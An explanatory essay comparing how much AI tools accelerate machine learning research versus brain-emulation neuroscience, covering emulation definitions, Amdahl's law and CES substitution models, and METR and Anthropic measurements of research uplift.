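# Whether AI tools speed up machine learning research faster than they speed up neuroscience

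## Two research programmes and what it means to speed them up

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs by training them on data. Neuroscience is the study of brains and nervous systems. Researchers in both fields now use the same AI tools: language models that write code, read papers and analyse results, and image-recognition software that labels microscope images. The tools may not help both fields equally. A machine learning researcher can usually test a new idea by running code, while a neuroscientist studying the mouse brain may need an animal, an operation on its skull and months of imaging before there is any data to analyse. This difference matters most to people who hope to reach human-like intelligence by copying a brain into a computer, because other researchers are using the same tools to try to build such intelligence from scratch.

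### Two experiments

A machine learning project starts with an idea, such as a new rule for how fast a model should learn. The researcher writes the idea into code and starts a training run, in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions fit the data. The researcher then scores the model on a fixed test and keeps the change if the score has improved. A small experiment takes minutes, while a training run for one of the largest models can take months and a lot of computing power.

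*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes a small-scale version of machine learning research that needs little human work. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, gave an AI agent (a language model that can edit and run code by itself) one file to modify, one score to improve and a fixed time limit for each attempt. Over two days the agent ran 700 experiments, roughly one every four minutes, and found 20 changes that made a small language model train faster. The same changes sped up training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Karpathy's training program was only 630 lines long, and he acknowledged that the work gets much more complex at the scale of the leading models. He thinks a swarm of agents can work on any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", which excludes many of the measures neuroscientists care about.

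A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and passes signals on. A synapse is the junction where one neuron signals to another, usually across a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). A spike is the brief electrical pulse that most neurons fire when they send a signal. Calcium imaging makes this activity visible under a microscope. Calcium enters a neuron when it fires, and a protein that researchers have added to the cell glows when it binds the calcium.

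To get that protein into a mouse, researchers usually inject a virus carrying its gene, then wait days or weeks for the neurons to make enough of it. They also operate to put a clear window in the skull. Breeding mice that carry the gene from birth avoids the injection but can take months or years, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). Imaging starts only after this preparation. In one of the largest recordings so far, the MICrONS consortium imaged about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, in 14 sessions of 80 minutes over six days. An AI agent can help analyse those sessions, but it has no obvious way to make neurons produce the protein sooner.

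### Emulation and simulation

Brain emulation is the part of neuroscience that shares a goal with AI research. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, took the word from computer science, where an emulator is a program that stands in for another machine by mimicking its low-level functions. In their usage, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, and an emulation also mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce them, at some chosen level of detail.

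They also give a stricter version. Write x(t) for the state of a brain at time t, I for its input and O(t) for its output. Then

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)),

where f carries the brain from one moment to the next and g turns its state into behaviour. A computer model has its own state X(t) and its own functions F and G. The model simulates the brain if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F = f as well, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. That last condition excludes a model in which a clever G produces the right behaviour from the wrong insides.

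Taken literally, the definition may be too strict for a model of any brain to meet. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny difference in the starting state grows until the model and the original diverge. To avoid this problem, Sandberg and Bostrom accept a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise.

Seventeen years later Zanichelli and colleagues kept the distinction and reviewed progress towards emulation in five animals: a worm, the larval zebrafish, the fruit fly, the mouse and the human. Their survey is technical and leaves out ethics and consciousness. To explain the difference between simulating and emulating a person, they imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. It would reproduce the writer's style and opinions. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would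 either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to work out the state of the writer's brain. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons therefore classes today's language models as very successful simulations.

How much detail an emulation needs is an open question. Schons's working definition of a faithful one asks for:

- a verified wiring diagram of every neuron
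- many cell types, including some that are not neurons
- connections that can grow and disappear
- neurons modelled in several compartments instead of as single points
- chemical signals that modulate the neurons and one another
- timing in milliseconds
- a virtual body.

No existing model meets this standard, even for the worm. Some of the items may turn out to be unnecessary, but Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can show which ones. Until then, researchers have to measure them all.

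Sandberg and Bostrom offered one reason for optimism. They proposed that emulating a brain does not require understanding how it produces intelligence, just as a person can copy a text in an unknown language. It would be enough to have a sufficiently complete database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. But if they are right, the main obstacle is measurement rather than insight, and AI tools whose chief strengths are reading, reasoning and writing code are less suited to measurement.

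### Recording, mapping and modelling

An emulation project needs three capabilities. The first is recording what neurons do in a living animal. Researchers use the recordings to choose settings for the model, such as how readily each neuron fires, and later to test the model. Common hospital methods for measuring brain activity are too coarse for this. Functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen, blends tens of thousands of neurons into each measurement even at a resolution of one cubic millimetre, and electrodes on the scalp blend millions.

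Researchers map the wiring after the animal has died. They preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices, usually with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes, which is called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a piece of nervous system and the synapses that join them. Electron microscopy reveals little about the molecules at each synapse, so a connectome made this way shows which neurons are connected but not fully how strong the connections are.

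Modelling is done entirely on a computer. Researchers write equations for the neurons, connect them according to the connectome and adjust the settings until the model's activity resembles the recordings. They can then test the model against recordings they had held back, or have it control a virtual body and compare its behaviour with the animal's. This work closely resembles machine learning research and runs on the same kind of graphics chips, so AI tools ought to help with it in much the same way. But Zanichelli and colleagues judge that a severe shortage of data limits current models.

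The size of the job depends on the animal. *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has about 300 neurons. An adult fruit fly's brain has 130,000 to 140,000, a mouse's has 63 to 70 million, and a human's has about 86 billion. A mouse brain therefore has roughly 500 times as many neurons as a fly's, and a human brain has more than 1,200 times as many as a mouse's.

"Neuroscience" here means the part of the field that brain emulation needs, which is recording, mapping and modelling at the level of single neurons. The wider field includes drug trials for depression and scanning studies of how people remember faces, most of which would bring an emulation no closer. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the aims of brain emulation, and that the total is probably below 5,000 even with the overlapping specialities included.

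That choice also affects which evidence counts. Much of the excitement about AI in biology concerns proteins and drugs, where success is only indirect evidence about emulation. A program that predicts protein shapes might help someone design a brighter calcium sensor. But a drug company can halve the time it takes to find a promising molecule without increasing the number of neurons that anyone records or traces.

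### What "faster" can mean

Suppose a neuroscientist has a ten-week project. She spends two weeks writing analysis code, two on the rest of her own work, and six waiting for an animal to recover, for a protein to build up, and for her turn at the microscope. Now suppose an AI tool cuts the coding time to half a week.

Her task speed-up, meaning how many times faster one piece of work gets done, is 4. Her labour uplift, meaning how many times faster she would have to work without AI to match what she does with it, is 1.6, because her own work has shrunk from four weeks to two and a half. The field speed-up is how many times faster a whole field advances towards a stated goal, in calendar time. If every project in her field looked like hers, the typical project would take eight and a half weeks instead of ten, a field speed-up of a little under 1.2. All three figures describe the same tool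 in the same laboratory, but an advertisement for the tool would presumably quote the task speed-up because it is the largest.

Machine learning researchers also have to wait, in their case for computers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that AI's effect on the overall pace of its research and development was "well short of" a doubling. A researcher at METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, argued in July that labour uplift at Anthropic could still be above 2. Research needs computing power as well as labour, and an assistant that writes code doesn't supply more chips. The researcher guessed that the overall pace would double only when labour uplift reached about 3.5.

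Speed can also mislead because people change what they do when a task takes less effort. In the same note, METR raises the possibility that AI writes some code more than 20 times faster than a person would, but that nobody would have bothered to write this code before, and that it is perhaps 5% to 20% as valuable as ordinary code. In a May survey of technical workers, METR (2026) therefore distinguished speed from value, which it defined as what respondents, their teams or their managers would find valuable. METR's analysis *Task Substitution and Uplift*, published the same month, separates the speed-up on old tasks, the speed-up on new tasks and the gain in value, and shows that the three can differ widely.

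The field speed-up is the best measure for comparing two fields, but it is the hardest to get. It requires a goal and a way to tell how near the field is to reaching it. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought brain emulation had the advantage, because its goal seemed well defined while nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success. The reverse now looks closer to the truth. AI researchers score their models on many shared tests, although no single test shows that the goal has been reached. Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation criteria among the main problems of brain emulation. Estimates for neuroscience have to rely on proxies such as the number of neurons recorded at once or the cost of tracing each one.

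### Why the order of arrival matters

De novo AI is AI that people design and train from scratch, like today's language models, rather than copy from a brain. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is de novo AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive work. The emulation-first strategy is the proposal to achieve brain emulation before AGI, usually because its supporters expect an emulated human to share human values. Zanichelli and colleagues include a milder version of this hope among the motives for the field, which is that an AI built like a human brain might be easier to align with what humans want.

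The strategy depends on emulation arriving before AGI, and so on how much AI tools speed up each field. The relevant tools are pre-transformative, meaning ones that help researchers but cannot yet replace them across a whole field. If these tools bring AGI forward by more years than emulation, the strategy becomes harder to carry out, even though neuroscientists get more done. A later AI that could do all of neuroscience by itself might well achieve emulation quickly, but AGI would already have arrived by then.

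## How a faster step becomes a faster field

An AI tool made the neuroscientist's coding four times faster, but her ten-week project still took eight and a half weeks. Much of the disagreement about AI and research concerns how general that result is. If the slow steps always limit the pace of research, there is a limit to how much even unlimited coding and reasoning can speed up a field. If researchers can use extra reasoning to run fewer experiments, the gains can keep growing. Economists and computer scientists have formulas for both cases.

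### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, covers the simplest case. The steps of a job follow one another, and people go on doing the same steps in the same amounts. If a share p of the time goes s times faster, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. The term 1 − p is the time that has not changed, and p/s is what remains of the time that has. For the neuroscientist p is 0.2 and s is 4, which gives 1/0.85, or about 1.18.

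Suppose AI does 40% of a field's work ten times faster. The formula gives an overall speed-up of 1/0.64, or about 1.56. If AI did that 40% instantly, the speed-up would be 1/0.6, or about 1.67, which is only about 7% more. Making 80% of the work ten times faster would give a speed-up of about 3.6.

The law assumes that no steps overlap. If the neuroscientist had been writing her code during the six weeks of waiting, finishing it sooner would not have produced her results any earlier. The law also assumes that she gains nothing by working differently, for instance by spending the hours she saves on planning a more informative experiment. Economists usually drop that second assumption.

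### The Cobb-Douglas function

A laboratory with one microscope and a great many analysts might get more out of the microscope than a laboratory with one analyst. The analysts could choose samples more carefully, stop unpromising experiments early and reanalyse old data. The Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, allows for this kind of replacement:

progress = labour^a × other input^(1 − a)

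Here a is a number between 0 and 1. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, while doubling labour alone multiplies it by 2^a. In AI research the input other than labour is mainly experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas. In neuroscience it would be animals, tissue and microscopes.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt suggested exponents for AI research of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute. (Mythos is an Anthropic model.) With compute fixed, staff who worked ten times faster would make about 3.5 times the progress. By coincidence, doubling progress also takes about 3.5 times the labour, and METR based its guess about Anthropic on this last calculation.

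If staff worked four times faster, research on algorithms would go about 2.15 times faster. Greenblatt attributes roughly a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster staff do not enlarge, so AI progress as a whole would go only about 1.75 times faster. Doubling the pace of AI progress would require staff to work 5.3 times faster.

These exponents are one informed person's guesses. Greenblatt also finds a labour exponent of 0.7 or 0.3 somewhat plausible. At 0.7, doubling the pace of research on algorithms would take 2.7 times the labour, and at 0.3 it would take ten times. The formula is meant only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

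Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe how to estimate the exponents from company accounts. A company that spends its research budget efficiently spends on each input in proportion to how much a small increase in it would help, so labour's share of the budget should equal its exponent. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. An exponent of a third would mean that doubling progress takes eight times the labour. The method assumes that companies know how much an extra researcher or chip is worth, and they may not.

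METR notes that AI companies' computing power, the other input to their research, is tripling every year. With Greenblatt's exponent, that growth multiplies their research input by about 1.6 each year, even if their AI assistants don't improve. A comparison between AI research and neuroscience therefore also depends on how fast neuroscientists can add animals and microscopes.

### One formula for both

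Amdahl's law and the Cobb-Douglas function are special cases of the constant elasticity of substitution function, or CES:

progress = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

L is labour and K is the other input, and both equal 1 today. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If computing gets 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company with an elasticity of 2 will raise its ratio of computing to staff by about 2%. With an elasticity near zero, it will hardly change the ratio, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing.

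When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and the formula becomes 1/(a/L + (1 − a)/K). Setting K = 1, a = p and L = s gives Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches Cobb-Douglas. With K still at 1, increasing labour alone can't raise output above (1 − a)^(1/ρ) if σ is below 1, but there is no ceiling if σ is 1 or more.

The table illustrates how many times faster progress becomes when two inputs have equal weight and only one of them changes.

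| Elasticity (σ) | Ten times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 32 | none |

With 10% more labour, every row would give a gain of about 5%. Even with ten times the labour, the top and bottom rows differ by less than a factor of two. We can therefore learn little about which row is right from the modest speed-ups researchers have seen so far. The rows give very different gains only when labour is very abundant, and the size of the gain then depends almost entirely on how far thinking can replace experiments.

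### Weak links

Many economists would choose a row near the top, or an even lower elasticity. Charles Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), argues that "weak links" will slow the economic effects of AI. A weak link is a task that limits the whole however well the other tasks go. His example, from the economist Michael Kremer, is the rubber O-ring that failed in cold weather and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Better engines would not have saved the shuttle. Jones also points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people "must still decide what matrix to invert, what hypothesis to test". In a lecture in May, Jones calculated that unlimited free software would make the United States only 2% richer, because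 software is 2% of its economy.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built this idea into a model of economic growth and set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. They rely mainly on many studies of how easily companies replace workers with machines, most of which put that elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat those figures as upper limits, because companies can also respond by changing which tasks they give to machines. They also note that payments for computers fell from about 4.3% of business income in the late 1990s to 3.0% recently, even as computing power grew enormously. An elasticity below 1 predicts this decline, since the price of an abundant input falls faster than people find new uses for it. If AI continues past patterns of automation, US growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 in their preliminary simulation.

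Small differences in the elasticity matter a good deal. Suppose AI provided unlimited cognitive labour, which makes up roughly a third of the US economy. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, report Jones's estimate as a 50% rise in output. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, puts the rise at 19%. At that share, the CES ceiling is 50% above today's output with an elasticity of 0.5 and 19% above it with 0.3, so a change of elasticity may explain the gap.

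These figures describe whole economies, and research could be different. Agrawal and colleagues model science as four stages: choosing a question, generating ideas, designing something to test, and testing it. They multiply the productivity of the four stages to get the productivity of science, so poor testing reduces the benefit of improving any other stage. This bottleneck is milder than Jones's because it sets no ceiling. If the other stages hold steady, making design ten times more productive makes science ten times more productive. They nonetheless warn that experiments and clinical trials may keep the overall gains small for a long time, which Jones's formula captures better than theirs.

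### Can researchers replace experiments with thought?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour in AI research. Their data covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages over that period, and they estimated an elasticity of 2.58 from how much more computing per employee the companies used as a result. An elasticity that high would make computing and researchers easy to substitute for one another, with no ceiling on what extra researchers could do.

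Some researchers think that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative. Those models have grown so quickly that such an experiment now costs more relative to wages, even though chips provide more computing power for the money. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity came out at −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

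The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would not bias the results if it were the same factor every year, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that a ratio that changed a lot over the decade could invalidate both estimates. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems fair.

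Much depends on whether small experiments predict what will work in large models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence as mixed. Researchers already extrapolate successfully from some very small training runs, but small experiments may reveal little about models that keep getting bigger.

Others, such as Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, have borrowed an elasticity from elsewhere in the economy. Epoch pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing. With equal weights, that would limit the speed-up in AI research to about six times on a fixed supply of chips. Tom Davidson disputes the comparison in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists usually estimate such elasticities from cases where the ratio of labour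 to capital varies about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands. Their data also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers cleverer. And when an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips.

Davidson's best reply is that a shortage of large experiments has not slowed progress in algorithms. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run has fallen sharply. If those experiments were the bottleneck, progress should have slowed. Davidson thinks the elasticity for AI research is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. With equal weights, that range puts the ceiling at 32 times today's pace or higher.

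Only part of this case carries over to neuroscience. Cleverer researchers could choose more informative experiments in either field. But a better training algorithm has the same effect as giving an AI company more chips, whereas a laboratory with a better analysis program still has the same number of mice. Neuroscientists also have no equally good equivalent of the small experiment. They can study a fly more cheaply than a mouse, but they can't learn from a fly's connectome how a mouse's neurons connect. The elasticity is therefore probably lower in neuroscience, at least for recording and mapping. This is an inference from how the work is done, since all the estimates above come from AI companies or the wider economy.

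METR's July note contains another kind of evidence, about substitution within a researcher's own job. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose that coding once took half their time, and that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instant, staff could at most double their other work, so they would need at most twice as much code. The reported eightfold rise is far above that limit, as is the 4.4-fold rise that remains after a rough correction for AI's wordier code.

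The note concludes that the elasticity between code and other work is at least 0.5. This is not comparable with the 0.5 in the table, because METR's formula measures amounts of work done and assumes people can move their time between tasks. Amdahl's law has an elasticity of zero in that formula. If coding took up half of researchers' time, METR's lower limit would raise the ceiling on labour uplift from 2 under Amdahl's law to 4. The higher ceiling helps researchers limited mainly by their own time, but one who can replace some reading with coding may still need just as many experiments.

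To get better evidence, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing and compare their progress. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Neuroscientists could answer the same questions, with microscopes and animals in place of computing.

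### Throughput and latency

All of these formulas treat the other input as an amount, such as a number of chips or microscopes, and leave out how long each experiment takes. Throughput is the amount of work a laboratory finishes in a given time, and latency is the time one piece of work takes from start to finish. Ten microscopes can produce ten times as many recordings as one, but a six-week experiment still takes six weeks on each. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, eight six-week experiments take 48 weeks, however many microscopes the laboratory has.

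The neuroscientist's AI tool cuts the latency of her project only slightly, but her labour uplift would let her run 1.6 times as many projects at once if she could get the animals and microscope time. Her field might speed up by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6, depending on whether it needs a long sequence of discoveries or a large number of similar results. Tracing the neurons in a mouse brain depends mostly on throughput, since people can work on different parts at once. Working out which measurements an emulation requires depends more on latency, because each answer affects what to measure next.

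Extra throughput also brings diminishing returns, because people who work in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. Economists call this "stepping on toes". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models it by raising research output to a power λ below 1. If λ were 0.7, a value chosen for illustration, ten times the parallel effort would yield only five times the progress. For similar reasons, Redwood Research considers a staff four times as large much less useful than staff who work four times faster.

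AI research also has latency. Chan and colleagues identify training runs, which can take three months or more, as its most significant slow process. Engineers can shorten a run by spreading it over more chips, but only up to a point. Companies can also keep improving a model after its main training run, or find algorithms that reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues do not know how far these workarounds can go.

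*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a hypothetical AI company with fewer researchers and much less time than today's companies, but the same total computing power. Anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect a company with a huge staff of very fast automated researchers to make much more. The comparison works because a company with enough chips can, within limits, use a year's worth of computing in a week. A neuroscience laboratory might not be able to use a year's worth of microscope time in a week, because preparing the mice could take that long.

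## How much AI tools speed up machine learning research

By October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025, and AI tools were probably the main reason. METR reached this estimate after studying the company's internal data for eleven weeks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and some of the increase may come from extra computing power rather than faster researchers.

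### Coding, running, scoring and choosing

AI tools help machine learning researchers a great deal with writing code and much less with choosing which ideas to test. Language models are well suited to code because it is text and because they can run it immediately to check whether it works. A working program is also easy to copy, so everyone in a company can use one person's improvement the same day. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

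Most of the eightfold rise in code per person happened within a few months. METR puts output at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026.

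Debugging has sped up too. A routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers with very little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this work would normally take two to three days, a speed-up of roughly ten times. In April, Claude also made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this, but Anthropic presumably would never have paid anyone to work on it for that long.

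Running an experiment takes computing power, which AI tools can supply only indirectly, by making the code more efficient. Anthropic tests this skill whenever it releases a model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

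The 52-fold speedup applies to one small training program. Researchers did not work 52 times faster, and Anthropic did not get better models 52 times sooner. Code that people have already optimised leaves less room for improvement, and a final training run for a leading model still takes months, so researchers can't repeat it hundreds of times to see which version works best.

An AI tool's work is easy to evaluate when a computer can score it, and automatic scores also help developers train models to be better at research. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and software rewards the successful attempts, so training is most effective on tasks with answers that software can check. Coding and mathematics have many such tasks, but software can't easily check a choice of research direction because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

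In an experiment published in April, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A method scored 0% if it did no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% if it did as well as training the strong model on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

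Evidence on how well AI models choose research ideas is mixed. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the person had made the better suggestion. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, the 64% figure does not mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The rise from 51% is more informative, though it depends on one Claude model judging other models' suggestions.

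AI models did less well on METR's tests of judgement. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measure of the length of tasks AI models can complete, where length is the time a task takes a person. The update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

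How much this weakness slows AI research depends on how much of the research requires judgement. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, Claude can already do most of the work. But the company also says its people now spend their time on the choices that remain, and to run ten times as many experiments, someone has to choose ten times as many. One researcher quoted in METR's assessment reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

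### Polls and trials

The easiest way to measure labour uplift is to ask people. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which avoids counting extra work of little value. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, thought it "very unlikely" that the company's labour uplift was as high as 4.

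METR got lower estimates in a survey of technical workers published in May. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI tools, but respondents estimated that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. When asked the same question about different dates, they estimated the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

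Such answers can track changes over time if people keep making roughly the same mistakes, but they are a poor guide to the size of the effect. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

A randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 gave it another reason for caution. Experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks for their own software, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. AI made them about 20% slower, though they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

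That slowdown is now out of date. The developers used models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and some of them had little experience with AI tools. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person about twelve hours. The trial is still important because the developers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Anthropic's staff have far more practice with AI tools, but nobody has shown that practice makes people good at estimating how long a task would have taken without AI.

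METR later wanted to repeat the comparison, but by then developers wanted to use AI so much that it could not run a trial in which they sometimes had to work without it. Their reluctance suggests that AI had become useful to them, but it also prevented METR from using the best method to measure how useful. If METR had run the trial with only the developers who were willing, it would probably have recruited the people and tasks that AI helped least.

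METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from the end of November, gave every participant an AI model and eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model.) METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

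The gain is large for two models that Anthropic released only a few months apart, and it comes on top of whatever Opus 4.6 already contributed, which the pilot could not measure. The task also had a single automatic score, and AI does best at that kind of work. A trial like this can show that a tool caused people to finish a particular task sooner, but not whether a company full of such people produces better models sooner, because the experiment leaves out most of what might hold the company back.

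### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR measured the pace of Anthropic's overall progress by looking at its models. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

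The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. A combined score is useful because any single test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

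Models that Anthropic had not released to the public strengthened the case. METR could place them on the same timeline by using the date most employees got access. These models make it much harder to argue that progress made one large jump, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Public models alone allow that reading, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Recently added unreleased models also raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to 1.9.

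The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains. A combined score also has no natural unit, so going from 100 to 110 may be harder or easier than going from 110 to 120, depending on how difficult the tasks are assumed to be. When METR varied such assumptions, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic had also made relatively slow progress for a while before late 2025, which may make the later pace look more impressive.

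When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The rest of the industry may also have sped up less than Anthropic. A comparison with neuroscience needs an estimate for the whole field of machine learning, so 1.4 may be the more relevant number.

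All these figures concern tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. If models are improving more slowly at choosing research directions, the index will not show it. Performance on long tasks is also hard to measure, because few people have completed them for comparison. Cotra noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) that METR's estimate of twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A benchmark trend can show that models are improving faster, but it gives only a rough idea of how much faster and doesn't explain why.

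METR relied on interviews and internal data to explain the acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. METR presented that percentage as a guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One named hiring as probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to code, but now tried far more of them.

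METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

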